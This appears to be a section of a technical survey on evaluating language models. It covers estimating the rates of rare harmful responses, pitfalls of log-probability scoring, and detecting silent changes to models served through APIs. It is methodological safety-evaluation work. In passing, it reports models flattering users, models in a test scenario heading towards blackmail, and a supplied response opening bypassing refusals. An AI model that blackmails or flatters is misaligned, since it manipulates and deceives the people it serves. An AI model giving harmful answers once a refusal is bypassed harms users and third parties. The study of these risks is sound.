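Once a tester knows which behaviour to look for, the next question is how often it occurs. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, began by checking how much ordinary tests miss. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, with no tricks to get around the safety training. For each request, they generated one response by greedy decoding and 10,000 by sampling at $T = 1$. Another model scored each response for harm from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.75 counted as harmful. The share of requests with at least one harmful response was:

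| Model | Greedy decoding | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Under greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B look equally safe, and almost as safe as Phi-4. After 10,000 samples, their results differ widely. Shallow safety alignment may partly explain this, since a single unlikely opening can lead to a harmful answer. Like leak@k, this measure can only rise with more attempts, so 74.0% means that the model can give harmful answers to most of the requests, not that it often does.

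With this many samples, even rare mistakes by the judging model could matter. If it wrongly flagged one safe response in 10,000, about 63% of requests to a perfectly safe model would appear to produce at least one harmful response. But the measured figure for Olmo 3 7B was only 17.9%, including any false alarms. If the judge is about as reliable on the other models' responses, false alarms explain at most a quarter of the figure for Llama 3.1 8B.

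### Reweighting samples from a less safe model

The experiment took more than three million responses per model, which is too many for routine testing. Angell and colleagues reduce the number with importance sampling, a standard method for estimating the probability of rare events. They sample responses from a less safe variant of the model and use the log-probabilities from both models to correct for the variant's higher rate of harmful responses.

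Let $p$ be the model under test, $q$ the variant, and $h(y)$ equal to 1 if response $y$ is harmful and 0 otherwise. Then

$$P(\text{harm} \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[h(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\, h(y)\right]$$

Each response has a weight of $p/q$. The tester draws responses from the variant, adds up the weights of the harmful ones, and divides by the total number drawn.

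Suppose a harmful response has a log-probability of −60 under the tested model and −52 under the variant. Its weight is $e^{-60+52} = e^{-8}$, or about 0.00034. If 300 of the variant's 1,000 responses are harmful and all have this weight, the tested model's estimated probability of giving a harmful response is 0.3 × 0.00034, or about 1 in 10,000.

Calculating the weights requires the log-probability of each harmful response under both models. Without these, the tester would know that the variant gives harmful answers 30% of the time but couldn't calculate the original model's rate. The variant must also give some probability to every harmful response the original model could produce. If a top-p cut removes some of these responses, the estimate will be too low.

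On the StrongREJECT requests, estimates from 1,000 weighted samples generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary ones. Angell and colleagues estimate that weighting reduces the number of samples needed by a factor of 10 to 20 overall, and report that 500 samples can be enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000. They also measured how often two models flattered the user or made up facts in reply to harmless but leading questions. The reduction was larger for flattery, the rarer of the two behaviours.

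These comparisons provide little evidence about rates below 1 in 10,000, because the reference values came from only 10,000 samples. Even at a true rate of 1 in 1,000, that many samples would contain only about ten harmful responses, giving a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.0005 to 0.0018. In the main comparison, Angell and colleagues excluded requests whose ordinary samples contained no harmful responses.

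A variant that is too different from the tested model also gives many harmful responses that the tested model would almost never write. Their weights are close to zero, so a few other responses dominate the sum. In the example above, a single harmful response that was equally likely under both models would have a weight of 1. It would add 0.001 to the estimate, ten times the contribution of the 300 others combined.

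### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Pernice and Aranguri avoid weights altogether in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026). Their method, logit path extrapolation, mixes the logits of the tested model with those of a less safe variant:

$$z(s) = (1-s)\,z_{\text{less safe}} + s\,z_{\text{tested}}, \qquad 0 \le s \le 1$$

This is Goodfire's amplification formula with a negative multiplier, $\alpha = s - 1$. The mixture equals the less safe variant at $s = 0$ and the tested model at $s = 1$. Between these values, harmful answers are common enough to count.

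The procedure starts near the tested model, at $s = 0.95$, and moves towards the variant in steps of 0.05, drawing ten responses at each step. When at least half comply with the harmful request, it reverses direction and draws more responses at each step, up to 100 in the experiments, until none comply. It then fits a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate and extends the line to $s = 1$. If 10% of responses comply at $s = 0.6$ and 1% at $s = 0.8$, the line predicts 0.1% for the tested model.

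Pernice and Aranguri observed that compliance rates below 50% roughly follow such a line, but they caution that this empirical pattern may not hold elsewhere. It should hold in the simple case where one token decides between refusing and complying. Mixing the logits then changes the gap between the two options at a constant rate, and while compliance is rare, its log-probability falls in proportion.

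The line can be badly wrong when a model has several ways to comply. Suppose one kind of harmful answer becomes ten times rarer with every 0.1 step, from 10% at $s = 0.6$ to 0.001% at $s = 1$, while another stays at 0.01% throughout. The samples would mostly show the first kind, so the line would predict 0.001% at $s = 1$. The true rate would be 0.011%, eleven times as high. Such an error would make the model look safer than it is.

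Small samples add further uncertainty. In the two-point example, with 100 responses at each point, one more compliant response at $s = 0.8$ would raise the prediction from 0.1% to 0.4%. The actual procedure usually uses more points, which reduces this problem.

Pernice and Aranguri took requests from the HarmBench benchmark with which Qwen3 4B had never complied in 100 responses. They then tested how well each method could pick out the ones with which the model complied at least once in 100,000. They report that their method matched the AUROC of ordinary sampling with up to 30 times fewer responses. AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, so this result doesn't show that the estimated rates are accurate. A method whose estimates were all ten times too high would have the same AUROC.

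The new method also beat importance sampling in this test. The comparison slightly favours the new method, because the importance sampling drew directly from the less safe variant, whereas Angell and colleagues had first searched for a variant that kept the importance weights stable.

### Events as rare as one in a billion

Importance sampling becomes harder as responses get longer. The weight of a response is the product of the probability ratios at its tokens:

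$$\frac{p(y)}{q(y)} = \prod_{t=1}^{L} \frac{p(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{q(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

Small per-token differences between the models can produce very large weights. If the tested model gives each of 50 tokens a probability 10% higher than the variant does, the weight is 1.1<sup>50</sup>, or about 117. At 20% higher, it is about 9,100.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train a variant specifically to keep these weights under control. The training makes the event more common and penalises the variant's KL divergence from the original model. It strengthens the penalty when the weights become too uneven. The reason for this balance is visible in the variance of the estimate. If $\mu$ is the event's true probability, $N$ is the number of samples and $r$ is the event's probability under the variant, then

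$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\mu^2}{N}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right]$$

The first term shrinks as the event becomes more common. The second contains $\chi^2$, which measures how unevenly the variant has raised the probabilities of the responses that count as the event. It is zero if those probabilities have all risen by the same factor. In that ideal case, with $r = 0.1$, 128 samples would give a standard error of 27% of the true value. Ordinary sampling would need about 14 billion samples to match that for an event with a probability of one in a billion.

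A tester may not notice when the second term is large. If the variant has learned to produce the event in only one way, its samples rarely include the other ways. The weights the tester sees then look stable, even though the estimate is far too low.

To know the true probabilities, Yang, Mittal and colleagues mostly chose simple events, such as a particular token $v$ appearing somewhere in a continuation. Log-probabilities give its rate without any need to see it. For each ordinary sample, they calculate

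$$\sum_{t=1}^{L} p(v \mid y_{<t})\;\mathbf{1}[v \text{ has not yet appeared}]$$

where the second factor is 1 until $v$ appears and 0 afterwards. The average of this sum over samples equals the probability that the token appears at all. Every sample contributes, even if the token never comes up. For the rarest events tested on GPT-2 Small in 50-token continuations, the standard error was only 0.74% of the estimate.

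The new method then estimated the same probabilities from sampled events and their weights. For 60 events on GPT-2 Small with probabilities between one in a billion and one in ten million, 95% of the estimates were typically within a factor of 15 of the true value with 128 samples. After accounting for the training of the variant, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events this rare.

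For more common events, the training takes more computing than it saves. The method used about 60 times as much computing as ordinary sampling to estimate the 0.26% probability of a continuation containing "the", "was" and "and" in that order. For events of this kind, it used less computing than sampling only at probabilities below about 1 in 10,000.

It is also unclear how well the method would work for harmful answers, which Yang, Mittal and colleagues did not test. They tested particular words and a profanity score on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and the gains were smaller on Gemma 2. Training needs a smooth signal that rises as the event gets closer. If the event is a particular token, that signal can be the token's log-probability. Harmful answers can take many forms, and a signal that captures only some of them could lead to the kind of underestimate described above.

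In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the tested model, without training a variant. At regular intervals, they shift the sampling budget towards the partial responses that seem most likely to end in the rare event. They report that this method is more efficient and reliable than ordinary sampling on safety-related tasks, for small and large models.

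### From one request to many

Each of these estimates applies to one exact prompt, but users phrase the same request in many ways. Angell and colleagues used Grok-3 to reword 309 of the StrongREJECT requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama 3.1 8B's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 0.28 with the worst rewording.

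The first figure is too small to check against 10,000 ordinary samples, so it could be off by a large factor. The second is easier to trust because ordinary sampling confirmed that the riskiest rewordings quickly produced harmful answers. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a weak guide to how the model will respond to the same request in practice.

In earlier work, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2025) estimated how often random prompts would make a small model choose a particular token under greedy decoding. The true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Importance sampling over prompts gave better estimates than fitting a distribution to the model's logits and extrapolating into its tail, and both methods beat ordinary sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026)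 extends this work by searching the network's internal activations, which avoids the difficulty of searching through discrete text.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) later forecast the worst case among a large number of future prompts. According to Angell and colleagues, this forecast required a probability of harm for each test prompt, but sampling took too much compute, so the researchers making it used the probability of one fixed harmful text, which leaves out every other phrasing.

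Angell and colleagues replaced that stand-in with their importance sampling estimates. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of prompts whose probability of harm is at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new prompts exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n$$

If 99.9% of prompts are below the threshold, the chance that at least one of 1,000 new prompts exceeds it is 63%. Using 30% of the 7,725 reworded prompts, Angell and colleagues predicted this chance well for the other 70%. But they divided the prompts at random, so both groups probably contained rewordings of nearly every request. Predicting the risk for requests on new subjects would be a harder test and closer to what a developer faces before release.

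## Where log-probabilities mislead

A log-probability measures how likely a model is to produce one exact text after one exact prompt. Testers usually want to know something broader, such as how often the model gives an answer in any wording or after any line of reasoning. Estimating this from log-probabilities can go wrong in several ways, and the estimate can be off by a factor of ten even when every log-probability is correct.

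### The first token and the answer that follows

Many multiple-choice tests take the most likely option letter at the first token of the response as the model's answer. This is quick, but a chat model may start with "Sure" or refuse. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared these first-token answers with the options that the models chose in their written answers. They tested six chat models on 414 opinion-survey questions and on MMLU's exam questions, and used a trained classifier to identify the option in each written answer.

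On the survey questions, the two methods disagreed in 66.2% of cases for Llama 2 7B and 13.3% for the 70B version. Refusals explained part of the gap but not all of it. The MMLU results were:

| Model | Mismatch | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
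| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

Methods can have similar accuracy scores and still disagree on many questions. For Mistral 7B v0.1, the methods gave different answers to about one question in seven, yet their scores were within a point of each other. A tester therefore has to compare the answers one by one.

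Telling the models to start with a letter usually reduced the mismatch on the survey questions but did not remove it. Adding a sample question with the answer "C" increased the mismatch for most models. With that sample, the first-token method gave C about 85% of the time for Llama 2 70B, while the written answers were spread more evenly.

Llama 2 7B refused every question in MMLU's moral scenarios section, although the first-token method still produced an answer letter for each. These letters can be useful to a tester looking for shallow changes because they may show which option the model would choose if it did not refuse, but they don't show what users would see.

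The problem also affects recent models. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) kept the model and the MMLU questions fixed and varied the prompt format and the scoring method. Three set-ups scored between 75.2% and 77.2%, but reading the answer letter at the first position after a chat template gave 21.1%, which is worse than guessing.

*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a failure can go unnoticed. The prompt quoted an exam question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D, then asked how many of 100 readers would get the question right. The permitted answers were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. In 118 of 120 cases, Qwen3 4B's most likely first token was a letter, because the model began by answering the quoted question. The five permitted numbers had a median total probability of about 10<sup>−15</sup>, but the scoring method rescales their probabilities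 to sum to one, so it still returned a normal-looking forecast. Across three Qwen3 models, the forecasts had an average AUROC of 0.49, no better than chance.

To catch this, Guo and colleagues add up the probabilities of the permitted answers' first tokens before rescaling. If the total is below 0.5, the model is more likely to write something else. Starting the response with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the total above 0.5 and the AUROC to 0.62. A low total is a warning, but it doesn't prove that the reading is bad. In another of their tests, "True" and "False" had a combined probability of less than one in ten million, yet their ratio predicted fairly well whether the model's answers were correct.

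In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) tested the same remedy on eight models and 14 benchmarks. Supplying an opening such as "my answer is:" raised average accuracy by 1.8 to 25.9 points, depending on the model. It also helps when the first token is a valid letter but not an answer choice, like the article "A" in "A possible answer could be C". But a supplied opening can bypass a refusal, as in the earlier safety tests, so the tester has to measure refusals separately.

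First-token log-probabilities can also exaggerate a change. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) made Gemma 4 31B start its solutions to school maths problems with each of its 20 most likely first tokens. The instruction-tuned version gave nearly all its probability to one opening but was about equally accurate with the others. The base version's accuracy fell from 70.0% with the most likely opening to 55.3% with the twentieth. A high KL divergence at the first token may therefore reflect little more than a fixed choice of opening word. In a refusal, however, the opening decides the outcome. The tester has to read the rest of the response to know which case applies.

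### One answer in many wordings

The probability of one text is only a lower bound on the probability of the answer it expresses. Suppose a tester wants to know whether training has suppressed a date, and the model can give it in three ways:

| Wording | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 July 1776 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| July 4, 1776 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| the fourth of July 1776 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
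| Any of the three | 0.60 | 0.58 |

A tester who scores only the first wording would report a tenfold drop, although the model gives the date almost as often as before. Adding the probabilities of the listed wordings works as long as none of them is the beginning of another. Otherwise the sum counts some responses twice.

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) describes the effect in multiple-choice tests. One question asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the only sensible option is "whirlpool bath". A language model gives much of its probability to "bathtub", which is also right but isn't one of the options. That leaves little for "whirlpool bath", so "puddle" may score higher. Similarly, GPT-3 chose "USA" over "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but chose "Canada" when the correct option was written as "U.S. of A."

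Their remedy is to measure how much the question raises an option's probability. If $x$ is the question, $y$ the option and $x_0$ a neutral phrase such as "the answer is:", the score is

$$\ln P(y \mid x) - \ln P(y \mid x_0)$$

A rare phrase has a low probability in both terms of the ratio, so its rarity largely cancels out. With the largest GPT-3 model, using this score raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA and from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA, but lowered it from 73.5% to 63.3% on a set of easy science questions. Because the score is a ratio, it also doesn't measure how often the model would give the answer. Summing the probabilities of the answer's different wordings is better for that, even though the list of wordings will never be complete.

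*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that competition from unlisted wordings cannot change the chosen option if their total probability is smaller than the gap between the top two options. For example, if the options have probabilities of 0.45, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05, only 0.10 lies outside the list, and the gap is 0.20.

Single-letter answers also have token variants, such as "A" and "a". *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports many cases in which combining such variants changed the top answer. To combine them, the tester should add the variants' probabilities, not their logits or log-probabilities.

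### Answers that follow a chain of reasoning

A reasoning model's answer depends on the text it writes beforehand. If $r$ is a reasoning trace, the overall probability of an answer $y$ is

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(y \mid r, x)$$

Suppose a model has only two possible traces for a dangerous request:

| Reasoning trace | Probability of the trace | Probability of the forbidden answer after it | Product |
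|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the request unsafe | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| Calls the request harmless | 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.098 |
| Overall | | | 0.107 |

A tester who generates one trace and then reads the answer's probability will get either 0.01 or 0.98, not the overall probability of 0.107. The more likely trace gives 0.01, about a tenth of the correct value. Real models have far too many possible traces to list.

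Testers therefore have to sample traces. Averaging the answer's probability over the sampled traces gives an unbiased estimate, but it is hardly more precise than counting answers. With 100 traces from the example, the standard error is 0.029 for the average and 0.031 for the count. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from which traces are sampled, and reading log-probabilities at the end of each trace does not reduce it.

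Real models can be just as divided. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) ran Qwen3 8B 100 times on prompts about whether to interview a job applicant. On the eight prompts they picked for their varied answers, the model said yes 46% of the time on average. The decision can also come suddenly. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found that, in most traces, one sentence moved the probability of the final answer from near its starting level to near its final level. The probability measured partway through a trace therefore depends mostly on whether that sentence has appeared yet.

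Some current evaluations use a single reasoning trace. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) lets Qwen3 8B reason once, ends the reasoning and reads the probabilities of the answer letters. This is reasonable for an average over many questions, because chance differences between traces largely cancel out, but it gives a poor estimate for any single question.

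Reasoning also changes what a high probability means. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, studied models that answer questions about images. They measured how well two signals separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. One signal was the probability of the answer's tokens and the other was the level of agreement among ten sampled answers. For Qwen3-VL 8B on visual maths problems, the results were:

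| Version | Accuracy | Answer probability | Agreement among samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 63.6% | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Prompted to reason | 70.4% | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| Trained to reason | 80.3% | 0.01 | 0.77 |

In the version trained to reason, the answer's probability carried almost no information about whether it was correct. Welch and colleagues argue that the reasoning has usually reached an answer by the end, so the answer's tokens become easy to predict, right or wrong. On another benchmark, they blanked out every mention of the answer in the reasoning and rescored the same answers. The measure of how well probability tracked correctness rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 without reasoning. Blanking out the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21, so the test is good evidence for their explanation. Agreement among samples is not always a safe substitute,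 because in identifying pet breeds it also became less informative when the model reasoned.

### Text the model would not write

Scoring works on any text, including text that would almost never come up in use. In *Agree to Disagree?*, Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025) examined this in tests of misgendering, in which a model refers to someone with the wrong pronoun. They converted three datasets so that each could be used for both a probability test and a generation test. The probability test counted a model as misgendering someone if it gave a fixed sentence the highest probability when the sentence contained a wrong pronoun. The generation test looked at the model's own continuation and counted it as misgendering if the first pronoun was wrong.

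Across six models, the two tests disagreed in 20.2% of cases. The correlation between them was close to zero for nearly every model and pronoun on one set of hand-written template sentences, but between 0.40 and 0.76 on sentences built from the models' own continuations. Subramonian and colleagues take this as a sign that models are unlikely to write the template sentences.

Some of the disagreement between the two tests has other causes. The probability test uses the most likely pronoun, while the generation test uses one random sample. A model that gives the right pronoun a probability of 80% would pass the first test but fail the second a fifth of the time, even if both measurements were perfect. The higher correlation is also partly a product of the method, because those sentences include text that the model wrote around the pronoun it chose. Still, a template score alone is weak evidence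 of how often a model misgenders people.

Supplying a reasoning model with hand-written thoughts causes a similar problem. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns into the reasoning of models that were heading towards blackmail in a test scenario. Sentences written by hand or copied from other traces had little effect on the outcome, while sentences with similar meaning that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects. A tester who used only hand-written text could wrongly conclude that the reasoning hardly matters.

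### Scoring a sentence or asking about it

Asking the model about a text, which is often the alternative to scoring it, can also mislead. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the two approaches on six models, the latest from the GPT-3.5 series. To test grammar, they checked whether the model gave "Every child has studied" a higher probability than "Every child have studied". They also asked the model which sentence was better, or whether each was a good English sentence. Other tasks covered the next word in a sentence and the plausibility of an event.

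In Hu and Levy's experiments, reading a model's probabilities directly nearly always worked at least as well as asking it questions. The further a question was from next-word prediction, the less its results correlated with the direct measurements. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to such a question does not show that the model lacks the knowledge. Similarly, after unlearning, a model's denial that it knows a fact is weak evidence that the knowledge has been removed.

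Their experiments also scored the questions by comparing the probabilities of replies such as "Yes" and "No", so they do not compare probabilities with samples. The difference was in the text that the model had to continue.

The result is less clear-cut in newer models. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested whether 17 models could tell which word in a sentence should be emphasised. If someone asks who Phil gave a book to, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a good answer and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is not. Direct scoring beat chance in every model, and in the smaller ones it did better than asking the model questions. But in several larger models, the most accurate method was to ask which of two sentences was better. Gemma 4 31B got 95.3% correct this way.

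Pasternak suggests that models rarely add emphasis unprompted, so both sentences have low probabilities, which are a poor guide to which sentence is right. To test this, he replaced capitals and bold type with random strings of symbols, which a model would be even less likely to write. Accuracy fell for both methods, but generally more for direct scoring. The either-or question was clearly more accurate in twelve cases, up from five. These results fit his explanation well, although they cover only one feature of language.

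The two approaches therefore tend to agree when the model is large enough to handle the question and the text is something it might plausibly write. Even then, they may not measure the same thing. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, found no sign that a model's answers predict its own probabilities better than they predict those of a nearly identical model. Some questions also can't be answered from the probability of the text. *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* (2025) tests whether models take "he" to mean John or Bill in an ambiguous sentence. The token "he" has the same probability under both readings, so the tester has to ask the model which man it refers to.

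### Guesses, fluency and noise

As the unlearning tests showed, a small probability on a forbidden answer may be only a guess, and comparing it with a single retrained model may not show whether it is. In the earlier example of the invented author's father, the probability of the same guess differed by a factor of up to 180 across three retrained models. If an unlearned model gave that answer a log-probability of −4.6, it would look suspicious compared with the lowest of the three, but not compared with the other two.

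Text can also score highly because it is fluent. *Once a Response, Always a Response* (2026), on detecting AI-written text, corrects for common words and phrases by subtracting the log-probability that a base model gives each token. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) argues that a sentence's probability also depends on how likely anyone is to express its message, so testers should compare sentences that differ in only one respect. To test whether a model has stored someone's birthday, for example, a tester could score the true date against other dates for that person, then score the same dates for other people.

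When no second model is available, changing the prompt can serve as a control. Pasternak ran every sentence pair again without its context. The larger models still scored slightly above chance, so some answers could be inferred from the sentences alone, but scores with context were much higher. Small differences may also be random variation, since a commercial API can return different probabilities for the same input. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) reports probabilities of 90% and 82% for one such answer.

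### Combining the methods

A tester who wants to know whether training removed an answer or only hid it can combine the three kinds of evidence as follows:

1. Sample about 100 responses from the models before and after training, with the settings that users will have, and read them. They show where in a response the answer appears and how the models word it.
2. Score the answer at that point in each wording and add up the probabilities. For option letters, check their total before rescaling. If the response needs a supplied opening, report the refusal rate next to the result.
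3. For a reasoning model, repeat the scoring after many sampled traces and average the results.
4. Score the same texts with several control models, or with a control prompt if there are none.
5. Check the total against a larger sample. If the answer has a probability of 0.02, then 500 responses should contain about ten examples, and the chance of finding none is about 1 in 24,000. None at all would suggest that the tester scored the wrong position or that the sampling settings cut the answer off. Far more than ten would mean that the list of wordings is missing some common ones.

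The last step works only for answers common enough to sample. If none of 500 responses contains the answer, the earlier bound for clean samples implies only that its probability is below 0.6%, at 95% confidence. Checking a smaller value requires more samples or one of the methods for rare outputs.

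## Detecting that a model behind an API has changed

All these measurements describe a model on the day of the test. A provider can later change the model behind an API, or the software and hardware that run it, without changing the name. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) counted ten documented DeepSeek releases under the name "deepseek-chat" in nineteen months. They also found that none of nine model developers gave outsiders a way to check that they were using the model from the published safety tests.

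A tester therefore needs to know whether two endpoints (addresses at which providers serve a model), or one endpoint at two times, have the same output distribution. Researchers have tested both log-probabilities and sampled text for this purpose on the same altered models, so this work provides the most direct comparison of the two kinds of evidence.

### Logprob tracking

Chauvin and colleagues' method, logprob tracking, requires only one token of output per request. The tester sends the prompt "x" and records the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens, of which APIs return between 5 and 20. In the main experiments, the researchers sent this request ten times to each of the two versions being compared.

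The tester has to repeat each request because identical requests return slightly different log-probabilities. Server load affects the rounding, as described earlier, and successive requests may go to different hardware. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, changing the number or version of the GPUs can alter a model's responses even under greedy decoding. When Chauvin and colleagues sent "x" to GPT-4.1 for two weeks, each token's log-probability fluctuated around a steady average. A tester can therefore compare averages instead of checking for identical values, which would raise constant false alarms.

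The list of returned tokens can also differ between requests. If a token appears in some lists but not in one whose lowest log-probability is −4.2, the method assigns it −4.2 there, since its true value can't be higher. This is cautious, but it understates the change when a token's log-probability falls far below −4.2.

With $\bar a_i$ and $\bar b_i$ as the average log-probabilities of token $i$ in the two versions, and $n$ as the number of different tokens seen, the test statistic is the mean absolute difference:

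$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\bar a_i - \bar b_i\right|$$

A permutation test then shows whether $S$ is larger than random variation would produce. It pools the 20 responses, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of ten and recalculates $S$. The p-value is the share of random splits that give a value at least as large as the observed $S$.

Log-probabilities can reveal a small change in a model with far fewer measurements than sampled tokens require. Suppose an update raises a token's probability from 0.30 to 0.31. A tester who counts sampled tokens needs about 33,000 from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level. The same update raises the token's log-probability by 0.033. If log-probability readings vary randomly between requests with a standard deviation of 0.02, fewer than ten from each version are enough.

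### Comparing sampled text

The best-known test on text alone comes from Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*. They gave models 25 short passages from Wikipedia in five languages to continue, and drew an average of ten continuations of each, up to 50 tokens long, at $T = 1$. The test compares the continuations pair by pair. If $k(y, y')$ is the number of positions at which two texts have the same token, the distance between distributions $P$ and $Q$ for one prompt is

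$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim P}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim Q}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P,\, y' \sim Q}[k(y,y')]$$

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is large when texts from the same source resemble each other more than they resemble texts from the other source. Randomly reshuffling the texts between the two sources can show whether the value is significant.

Counting matches by position is crude because one extra word shifts everything after it. If each word is a token, "The match ended in a draw" and "The match finished in a draw" agree at five of six positions, but "The match finally ended in a draw" agrees with the first sentence only at the first two. Even so, this count needed fewer samples than the alternatives Gao and colleagues tried, such as counting exact duplicates, which rarely occur in small samples of long texts.

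The test had a median power of 77.4% against models with rounded weights or a hidden watermark in their text, meaning that it detected the change in about three of four attempts. It was much weaker when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. It also detected, more than half the time, that a model had been fine-tuned on computer code for 42 training steps, even though the test passages came from Wikipedia. Fine-tuning on one subject can change a model's answers on others, which is why even an uninformative prompt such as "x" can be enough to detect a change.

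Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar per test. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) got weaker results from the same test in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*. On smaller models, the test detected 8-bit rounding less than 20% of the time, and usually no more often than its 5% false-alarm rate. They also trained text classifiers on 10,000 examples to distinguish original models from rounded ones, but these did no better than guessing.

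### The same small changes, tested both ways

Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to compare the methods on changes of known size. For each of five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, they made 58 altered versions by fine-tuning the model for 1 to 512 steps, removing some of its weights, or adding random noise to them. To imitate a busy server, they mixed the test prompts with other users' requests.

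They compared logprob tracking with Model Equality Testing and with a small multiple-choice test, which asks 100 algebra questions from MMLU and compares the accuracy on each. The AUROC shows how well each method separates altered models from the original:

| | Multiple-choice test | Model Equality Testing | Logprob tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.878 | 0.670 | 0.915 |
| 95% interval | 0.802–0.944 | 0.612–0.731 | 0.864–0.958 |
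| Input tokens per comparison | 210,000 | 29,000 | 28 |
| Output tokens per comparison | 9,900 | 20,000 | 20 |
| Yearly cost | $332 | $146 | $0.14 |

The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices and one response to each prompt every hour, so each comparison uses 20 hours of data. Logprob tracking is clearly better than Model Equality Testing. Its accuracy advantage over the multiple-choice test is less certain because the intervals overlap, but logprob tracking costs less than 1/2,000 as much.

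The averages depend on how many easy and hard changes the benchmark contains, so the smallest change each method can detect is more informative. Model Equality Testing reached an AUROC of at least 0.9 only when half of a model's weights were missing, and the multiple-choice test reached it when a sixteenth were missing. Logprob tracking reached it with about one weight in a thousand missing, the smallest amount tested. It could also detect a single step of fine-tuning on one conversation.

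All three methods struggled with low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), a cheaper kind of training that leaves the original weights alone and adds the product of two small matrices to them. In the smallest model, 256 steps of LoRA moved the weights about as far as one step of ordinary fine-tuning. Chauvin and colleagues explain this by the limited rank of the added matrix. If an ordinary update has singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, the best approximation of rank $k$ has size

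$$\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_k^2}$$

which leaves out the contribution of all the smaller values. This is probably only part of the reason. Their LoRA runs changed only the attention layers and used the same very low learning rate as ordinary fine-tuning, whereas developers usually choose a much higher one for LoRA. Real LoRA updates may therefore be easier to detect than these.

### Four months of commercial endpoints

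The method is cheap enough that Chauvin and colleagues could query 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. Each hour, they compared each endpoint's last 24 responses with the 24 before them. They reported a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

With a threshold of $S = 1.0$, the method flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Nobody outside the providers knows how many real changes there were, so the false-alarm and detection rates are unknown. The threshold was strict, since it required the listed tokens' probabilities to change by a factor of about 2.7 on average. It would probably miss the effect of a single training step, which the method can detect in the laboratory.

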